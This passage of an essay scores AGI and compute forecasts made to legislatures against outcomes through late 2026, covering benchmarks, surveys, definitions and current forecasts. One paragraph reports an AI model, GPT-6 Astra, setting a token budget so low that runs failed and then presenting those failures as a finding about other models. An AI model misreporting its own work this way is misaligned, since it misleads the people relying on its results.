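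Both inputs are uncertain. OpenAI aimed only for estimates correct within a factor of two or three, and Epoch AI marks its figure for GPT-4 as low-precision. AlphaGo Zero is also an awkward starting point, because it used most of its computing power to simulate games. The table tests how much these problems matter. The last row leaves out the AlphaGo systems and starts from Google's 2016 translation system, which OpenAI put at 79 petaflop/s-days.

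| Assumption | Growth to GPT-4 | Shortfall against 145,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both estimates are correct | 130-fold | 1,100 times |
| AlphaGo Zero was three times smaller and GPT-4 three times larger | 1,200-fold | 120 times |
| Growth starts from Google's translation system | 3,100-fold | 47 times |

The last row is too favorable to Brockman because it counts almost seven years of growth, while his forecast covered five. Even so, the growth falls far short of what he predicted. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained large models without announcing them, but a secret run a thousand times the size of GPT-4 is hard to believe. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 two years after Brockman's deadline, and its training run was still only about 1/47 the size of the one he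 had forecast for 2023.

### Why growth fell short

Two weeks after the hearing, Carey pointed out that the main obstacle was money. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so most of the growth would have to come from higher spending. On those figures, a run 145,000 times larger would have cost between about $80 billion and $550 billion in 2023. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one run, roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1% of national output.

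Carey concluded that private companies could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and called Brockman's five years "a bold prediction". He made a small error in combining the two growth rates, which made his projected costs rise too slowly. Correcting it lowers his estimate to 3.5 to 4.2 years and slightly strengthens his objection.

The trend was also less regular than it looked. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 notable systems, whereas OpenAI's original analysis had used 15. It separated them into two groups: ordinary systems, whose computing power doubled about every six months, and very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in 2015, whose computing power doubled about every ten months. A line drawn from the small systems of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero crosses from the first group to the second, which makes it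 steeper than the trend in either. Doubling every ten months gives 64-fold growth in five years, much nearer to what happened. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction between the groups, but a larger sample would at least have shown how much the 3.5-month doubling time depended on a few systems.

Growth in the computing power used to train the largest models almost stopped at about the time Brockman testified. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, the most demanding model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) concluded that developers could not sustain the growth rate OpenAI had reported for long. Growth then resumed. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4, less than three years later, took about 70 times as much.

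Brockman's written prediction was therefore more accurate than his spoken one. The largest known run hardly grew in 2018 and 2019, so it did not grow substantially every year. But his written prediction was about what the technology allowed, and over five years it allowed a 130-fold increase. Moore's law, at the 18-month doubling time he used for comparison, would have meant about a tenfold increase.

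### What the missed forecast means for his argument about AGI

Brockman had cited the growth in computing power as a reason not to rule out early AGI, and Carey tried to work out what that growth would mean. He took estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain and multiplied them by 18 years, the length of a childhood. The median result was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have reached around the end of 2021. GPT-4 used about 240,000, roughly 27 times less. But the estimates ranged from 200 to 70 trillion petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had already passed the lowest without being anywhere near AGI. GPT-4's shortfall from the median is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

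Garfinkel objected in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's data could easily support the opposite conclusion. If AI needed 300,000 times more computing power to improve as much as it did between 2012 and 2018, each improvement was expensive. Progress might soon slow if spending could not keep rising at that rate.

Spending did fail to keep up, but AI still improved fast enough for researchers and forecasters to bring their AGI dates forward, partly because algorithms got better. With better algorithms included, the 2026 look back at Cotra's model put growth in effective computation at 10.7-fold a year. Brockman's doubling time implies 10.8-fold a year. The match is a coincidence and does not make his forecast correct, because he was predicting computing power alone. But it shows how a witness can be wrong by a factor of a thousand about one cause of progress without being equally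 wrong about the progress itself.

### Warnings about misuse

On 25 July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that AI tools could already supply some of the specialist knowledge a biological attacker would lack, though incompletely and unreliably. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he thought a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would supply everything that was missing and so enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He based this on a six-month study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts.

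His window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Senator Blumenthal had already left out the third year in his opening remarks, when he said that a number of the witnesses had "put the timeline at 2 years" for some of the most severe biological dangers. He also described a risk as something people would see.

In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to produce such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies said they had not established that their models were this dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models outperformed experts with PhDs on questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The *International AI Safety Report*,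 which Bengio chairs and many governments support, confirmed in February 2026 that several developers had added safeguards for the same reason as Anthropic.

In a controlled trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help beginners succeed in a laboratory, which is different from answering questions. Beginners who could use mid-2025 AI models were not significantly more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than beginners who had only the internet.

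Amodei was therefore right about when developers would have to take the danger seriously, but these assessments do not show that AI could supply everything an attacker lacked. The absence of an attack could not prove him wrong, because he predicted a risk, not an event. He gave no probability, so his prediction cannot be judged more strictly.

Nine days later, Bengio made a broader prediction to a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. This was not strictly a claim to a legislature, though he referred the group's members to his Senate testimony for the details. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he expected misuse to pose direct threats to "the democratic process and national security" within one to three years, or between August 2024 and August 2026.

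The first threat to democracy came before the period his prediction covered. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute who studied the 2024 elections found no evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had changed a result. On national security, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

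Bengio's prediction came true, but it was easy to fulfil, since a "direct threat" need not do much harm. In the same sentence he wrote that people might lose control of AI in as little as five years, "with great uncertainty". Those five years end in August 2028, so this more serious warning is unresolved.

### Milestones in the 2016 survey

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about human-level AI and about when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks. The table compares the median answers for five of those tasks with what happened.

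| Task | Median forecast | What happened | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in July 2019 | Less than a year too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | A leading robot of 2022 needed up to two minutes for each garment | Too early |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 | About three years too late |
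| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by early 2023 | About three years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90 | About 24 years too late |

Nobody was appointed to rule on the survey's predictions, so some of these verdicts are a matter of judgement. For example, Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, and teachers would disagree about which chatbot first wrote an essay that deserved a high grade.

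The Putnam forecast is by far the worst in the table, but its predicted date is after 2026, so by 2026 it could only be shown to be too late. A fairer test uses only forecasts whose dates had arrived by 2026, because those could have been either too early or too late. Of the four that remain, three were too late and one was too early, and the forecasts for the writing and programming tasks were off by about three years. These are respectable results for predictions made up to a decade ahead.

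The exception is folding laundry, a physical task. The researchers expected robots to do it four years before AI could write a good history essay, but the essay writing came first.

### Mathematics forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025.

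Google published Minerva, a language model trained on scientific and mathematical text, almost on the last day of the first forecast period. It solved 50.3% of the problems. The forecasters had expected the score to rise about six percentage points in a year, but it rose more than 43. Minerva nearly reached the score they had forecast for three years later.

Forecasters underestimated progress on two of the other three benchmarks, a broad test of academic knowledge and, by a small margin, a test of recognising actions in videos. They overestimated progress on the third, which tests whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, forecasting a score of 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

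Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were still revising their forecasts four months after Minerva's release, so they could take it into account, but they still underestimated progress in mathematics. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the probabilities participants had given to this result and three others.

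| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were surprised four times in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of bad calibration than a single surprise would be, since an event with a 2.3% chance still happens about once in 43 times. The four results are not independent tests, however. The same general improvement in language models raised all the scores, so someone who underestimated it would be wrong on every question. The experts did better on each question but were also too cautious.

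### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Forecasters most often predicted dates that were too late for text-based tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They predicted dates that were too early for laundry and resistance to deception, and Brockman's forecast of computing power was far too high. These cases suggest that people underestimated how much developers could achieve with the computing power they had, and overestimated progress on handling physical objects and on reliability.

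This pattern makes it hard to correct a predicted AGI date from a benchmark result. Developers can train a system on thousands of mathematics problems and mark its answers automatically, but they have no comparable way to train it to run a company for a year. Most definitions of AGI cover both kinds of work, and the stricter ones are met only when a system has every required ability. Gold at the Olympiad removed one reason to expect a long wait, but it did not change others, such as robotics and long-term memory.

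A good record on short-range questions also doesn't identify the people to trust about distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, which fits what Zhang and colleagues had found earlier among AI researchers.

Even someone who wanted to use the Olympiad result to adjust the forecast for advanced AI would have to choose how. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035, and it came in 2025, ten years early. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, so taking off the same ten years gives 2050. But the gold medal also took only about a fifth of the time they had expected, and shortening the wait for advanced AI in the same proportion gives about 2030, roughly 20 years earlier than the first method.

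## What AI could do by December 2026, and what forecasters say now

AI went much further in mathematics in 2026 than the Olympiad gold of the year before. By October it had solved hundreds of important open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd adds that in September it seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million reward, though formal validation could take several years. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute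 it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

These results do not settle whether AGI has arrived, because the definitions behind the claims made to legislatures all cover much more than mathematics.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Greg Brockman gave the House this definition in 2018. Latent Space reports that he said AGI was here at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the same model the automated AI research intern he had wanted. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because an intern is usually less capable than other staff.

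Epoch AI tested models on office work that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

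Newer models came out within weeks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

This result slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could do acceptably at the first attempt most of the time. If Epoch drops tasks once AI masters them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look incapable. On the other hand, all of the tasks are desk work at a research organisation, which is probably easier for AI than most paid work.

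Software is one of AI's strongest areas, but people remain closely involved even there. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That is considerable autonomy, but a system with that success rate still needs supervision.

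On this evidence, AI met neither part of OpenAI's definition in late 2026. It outperformed people at some valuable work, including parts of mathematics and programming, but not at most of it, and it still needed frequent direction. If physical work counts, as Brockman's example of cleaning up disaster sites suggested, AI fell further short. Todd adds that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. This is weaker evidence that AI fell short, because employers can take years to adopt a machine that outperforms their staff.

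### The full range of cognitive tasks

The White House's definition covers every kind of cognitive task, so AI doesn't meet it if people are still better at even one. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 is a useful check because people could solve all its interactive environments when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, while leading models scored under 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

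That score came from a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The standard figures are the better guide here because the definition concerns what a system can do when nobody has arranged the task to suit it. These scores are still remarkable after only eight months, but they are below human performance on a test of reasoning. Epoch also found weaknesses, such as cluttered graphics and poor judgement about what an experiment has shown.

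Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The term fits a model that has solved two open problems in theoretical physics but cannot yet meet the standard for a research organisation's routine work. This unevenness also makes the White House's definition hard to satisfy, because a jagged system fails wherever it is weakest.

Yoshua Bengio's 2023 definition is easier to meet, because it requires only AI comparable to or stronger than people on most cognitive tasks. The best models probably met it by late 2026 if each examination question or programming exercise counts as a task, but Epoch's results suggest that they did not if tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them at work.

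### The survey definitions

Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the least demanding of those used in the surveys. It requires AI to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person does them. A model can fall short of Epoch's specialists and still match a typical office worker, so AI may have been close to this standard for many desk jobs. But many other jobs, such as nursing, building, cooking and cleaning, involve physical work, and 80,000 Hours describes robotics as lagging behind other AI. AI did not meet the definition in 2026 unless one leaves out physical work, which the wording does not allow.

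Zhang and colleagues required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and Grace and colleagues required them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions are further from being met than Müller and Bostrom's, for the same reasons, and full automation of every occupation is at least as far away.

AI comes closest to meeting the cost part of Grace and colleagues' definition. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 words), far less than a human writer would charge. However, Hong and colleagues point out that a person must still find and fix the mistakes in work that falls short. A fair comparison includes that person's wages, and for some tasks the checking may cost more than doing the work.

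### Metaculus's tests

Neither of Metaculus's AGI questions had resolved when the site listed them in the second half of 2026. The question on weakly general AI was close to resolving. According to Blockchain News, Mollick said in February that leading models had met every criterion except the one for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Mollick's count may be generous, since people disagree about what counts as passing a Turing test, and a single system has to pass all four tests. Developers also have little commercial reason to make a general system master a 1984 video game, so the question could stay open long after they are able to.

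The best models can probably pass the stricter question's tests of expert knowledge and interview-level programming, since GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to Latent Space. They are less certain to pass the two-hour Turing test with images and audio. The last test, assembling a model car from written instructions, depends on robotics and is probably the main obstacle.

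The medians moved back and forth after 2023. The table shows the last reading from 2023 and later ones, including those from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) in February and June 2025 and from a Metaculus list in June 2026.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI, median | General AI (stricter), median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
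| December 2024 | – | 2031 |
| February 2025 | 2026 | – |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030, or April 2030 in another reading |

A dash marks a date without a recorded reading.

The forecast that weakly general AI would arrive in January 2026 was too early, at least under the question's exact criteria. Between mid-2023 and June 2026, the expected date moved 29 months later while about 36 months passed, so weakly general AI stayed roughly two years away for most of that time. The median date for the stricter question moved about two years later and then, during 2026, about three years earlier. Forecasters remain unsure about that date. When the median was November 2030, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would come after October 2036.

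### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey used a very demanding definition of AGI, limited to non-physical work. It required a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

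The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and a median year of 2047.

These years cannot go straight into a comparison with other medians, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives

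- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of many people's answers as if one person had given them all. It is a decade later than the 2047 median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which also included physical tasks in its definition. The panel included more kinds of expert and answered a different question, so the gap does not show that expert opinion moved later.

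AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers again in December 2024. Todd cites the median forecast that AI would not solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. The September 2026 result, which mathematicians have yet to validate, came less than two years after the survey.

### The November revisions

The largest recent changes in individual forecasts came after METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to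 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The study nevertheless changed some forecasts sharply. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this as AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best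 human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their explanation was that METR's figures implied AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those would affect nearly all the dates, and the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

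In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the same study, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In 2022, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2040.

### A sceptic's reply

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first largely accepted METR's findings but came to think that people were revising their forecasts too quickly. He argues that AI that can automate AI research may not soon be able to do everything else, because other fields may need data that developers can collect only slowly. METR studied only AI research, so its findings don't show whether he is right. His objection is very important for AGI because most definitions require competence in many fields.

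Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. METR ruled out one other explanation, faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but it did not rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which would speed up progress further.

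Some of the evidence for a large speed-up came from informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, they said they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power to keep using AI, which Tadepalli calculated implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

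This is a strong reason to distrust the polls, but the comparison is not quite fair. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which was already capable, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. The true gain from AI is probably higher than 1.3 times, as Tadepalli accepts, but the answers provide no evidence that it is as high as seven times.

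In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, which gives his view some support. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

### The range of current forecasts

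In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

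| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, stricter question | One system that passes four tests | Median of 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work | 20% by 2039, 50% by about 2057 |

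Differences in the events being forecast explain only part of this range. Lifland and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts both estimated the chance of AI that can do all office work at a very high level. Lifland and colleagues gave it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the experts gave AGI a 20% chance by 2039. The experts answered six months earlier, before METR's study, so some of them may have changed their forecasts since.

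Some new predictions are as hard to check as the old testimony. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich marks his own predictions each year, and judged two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. He will have to decide what he meant by AGI before he can mark this one.

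### Present forecasts as evidence about old claims

A current forecast gives the probability that an unresolved claim will prove right. If the forecast chance of AGI by year T is F(T), a claim that AGI will arrive by T has probability F(T) of being right, and a claim that it will not has probability 1 − F(T).

Forecasts disagree on whether Barbara Comstock's 2018 claim that AGI was decades away will prove right. If "decades" means at least 20 years, she will be right if AGI has not arrived by mid-2038. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, which implies about an 80% chance that she is right. Erdil's median of 2040 implies a chance of slightly more than 50%. Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that a system would pass the stricter tests by October 2036, which implies a chance of less than 25%.

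Where a witness gave a definition, it should decide which forecast to use. Metaculus's tests are a poor match for claims about AI that could do most paid work, as is the Forecasting Research Institute's definition for claims about a robot that could do housework. Comstock spoke of robots or machines with human intelligence, and no current forecasting question closely matches that description.

Small differences between a claim and a present forecast mean little because forecasts can change quickly. The median forecast on Metaculus's stricter question moved by about three years during 2026, and Lifland and colleagues went from making slight revisions to issuing urgent warnings in under three months.

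### Errors in common

Even if current forecasters agreed, they might all be wrong in the same direction. Averaging many forecasts removes individual mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose that each of n forecasters typically misses by σ years, and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. Then the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 people each typically miss by ten years and their errors are unrelated, their average misses by about one year. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their average misses by about seven years, and adding another thousand people barely reduces the error.

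Shared errors are a problem in AI forecasting. Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts, the public and Todd himself had nearly all expected slower progress than occurred. The exceptions were mostly leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. In one example of underestimated progress, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

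If forecasters are making the same error about AGI, their current median dates are too late. But the recent surprises were mainly in mathematics, software and revenue, which cover only part of what AGI requires, and Metaculus's forecast of weakly general AI by January 2026 was too early. Tadepalli calls people's recent revisions "suspiciously asymmetric", and several prominent forecasters have moved to earlier dates because of one study of one company. Forecasters who correct for their last shared error could therefore all end up with dates that are too early.

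AI systems may eventually provide forecasts that are partly independent of human ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly their accuracy declines on other kinds. The systems also learn from what people have written, so they may have picked up human errors about AGI.

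Interim verdicts on a claim are safest when forecasters agree about it despite disagreeing about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are among the most cautious forecasters in 2026, but they still give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. None of these forecasts would support a witness who thought AGI would probably never arrive.

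## Who was too early, too late or too sure

Between 2016 and 2023, legislators heard at least 22 claims that implied a year for AGI. One of them, Senator Blumenthal's remark that superhuman AI was perhaps "just a couple of years away", had proved wrong by December 2026. Three are too vague to score, and the other 18 are still open.

In the table below, "decades" counts as at least 20 years, "many decades" as at least 30, "a few" as three and "a couple of decades" as 20. The forecasts are medians, taken from Müller and Bostrom for 2016 and from the surveys by Walsh and by Grace and colleagues for 2018. For 2023, the first figure comes from Metaculus's stricter question and the second from the latest survey of AI researchers. The last row comes from a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, in which Bengio defined AGI as systems that match or surpass people in "most or all knowledge work"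 and gave a longer range than in his July testimony.

| Date | Speaker | Role | Words or substance | Implied years | Nearest forecast | Status, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2016 | Price | Philosopher | "Well within this century" | Before 2100 | 2040 | Open |
| 2016 | AAAI and UKCRC | Scientific bodies | "Many decades away" (superintelligence) | 2046 or later | Before about 2070 | Open |
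| May 2016 | Cotton-Barratt | Researcher | Even odds by some date from 2040 to 2050 | 2040 to 2050 | 2040 | Open |
| May 2016 | Blackwood | Committee chair | 10% potential in the 2020s | 2020 to 2029 | 2040 | Open |
| May 2016 | Jennings | Academic | Not in the "lifetime" of anyone present | After about 2070 | 2040 | Open |
| May 2016 | Delvaux | Legislator | Possible "within the space of a few decades" | By 2046 | 2040 | Open |
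| Oct 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Government body | Not "for at least decades" | 2036 or later | 2040 | Open |
| Nov 2016 | Brockman | Company co-founder | "Ten to a hundred years away" | 2026 to 2116 | 2040 | Open |
| June 2018 | Comstock | Subcommittee chair | "Decades away" | 2038 or later | 2061 | Open |
| June 2018 | Persons | Official | Unlikely "for decades if at all" | 2038 or later, or never | 2061 | Open |
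| June 2018 | Brockman | Company co-founder | "Can't confidently rule it out" | Possible by 2023 | 2061 | Too vague |
| May 2023 | Marcus | Academic | "Maybe let's say it's 50 years" | 2073 | 2031; 2059 | Open |
| July 2023 | Musk, through Khanna | Entrepreneur | "5 to 6 years away" | 2028 to 2029 | 2031; 2059 | Open |
| July 2023 | Kitchen | Policy analyst | Five years is aspirational | Probably after July 2028 | 2031; 2059 | Open |
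| July 2023 | Mahmoudian | AI ethicist | "Obviously" not in five years | After July 2028 | 2031; 2059 | Open |
| July 2023 | Bengio | Academic | A few years to a couple of decades | 2026 to 2043 | 2031; 2059 | Open |
| July 2023 | Hinton, through Russell | Academic | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | 2031; 2059 | Open |
| July 2023 | Hassabis, through Russell | Company head | Would not be surprised by "something like AGI" in a decade | By 2033 | 2031; 2059 | Too vague |
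| July 2023 | Blumenthal | Subcommittee chair | "Perhaps just a couple of years away" | July 2025 | 2031; 2059 | Passed, too early |
| Autumn 2023 | Colleagues of a Lords witness | Researchers | "As little as five years" | Autumn 2028 at the earliest | 2031; 2059 | Open |
| Autumn 2023 | Another Lords witness | Expert | No universal intelligence can "ever dominate" | Never | 2031; 2059 | Too vague |
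| 2023 | Bengio | Academic | "A few years to a few decades" | 2026 to 2053 | 2031; 2059 | Open |

The table leaves out remarks that give no years, such as Osborne's "a very distant prospect", the European Parliament's "in the long-term" and Altman's "this may take a long time".

### How little the wait has settled

These verdicts assume that AGI had not arrived by December 2026. Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. If he was right, his minimum of ten years was slightly too long, since it ended on 30 November 2026.

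The absence of AGI might seem to favour the people who said it was decades away, but it favours them very little, because most of their rivals did not expect it by now either. To measure how far an event favours one claim over another, divide the probability that the first claim gave it by the probability that the second gave it:

new odds = old odds × P(event, if the first claim is right) / P(event, if the second is right)

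Read strictly, the White House's "at least decades" ruled out AGI before 2036. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025, and so a 90% chance of none. The absence of AGI by then therefore favours the White House by only 1 to 0.9. If the two had seemed equally believable beforehand, the White House would now have a 53% chance of being the better guide.

The next table extends the calculation by interpolating linearly between each survey's 10% and 50% years. It includes Müller and Bostrom's survey because that was the one the White House had.

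| If there is still no AGI at the end of | "Not before 2036", against Grace and colleagues | "Not before 2036", against Müller and Bostrom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 53% | 55% |
| 2030 | 54% | 58% |
| 2035 | 56% | 62% |

Nineteen years without AGI would raise an undecided reader's confidence in the White House's claim to only 56% or 62%, but AGI in 2030 would refute it.

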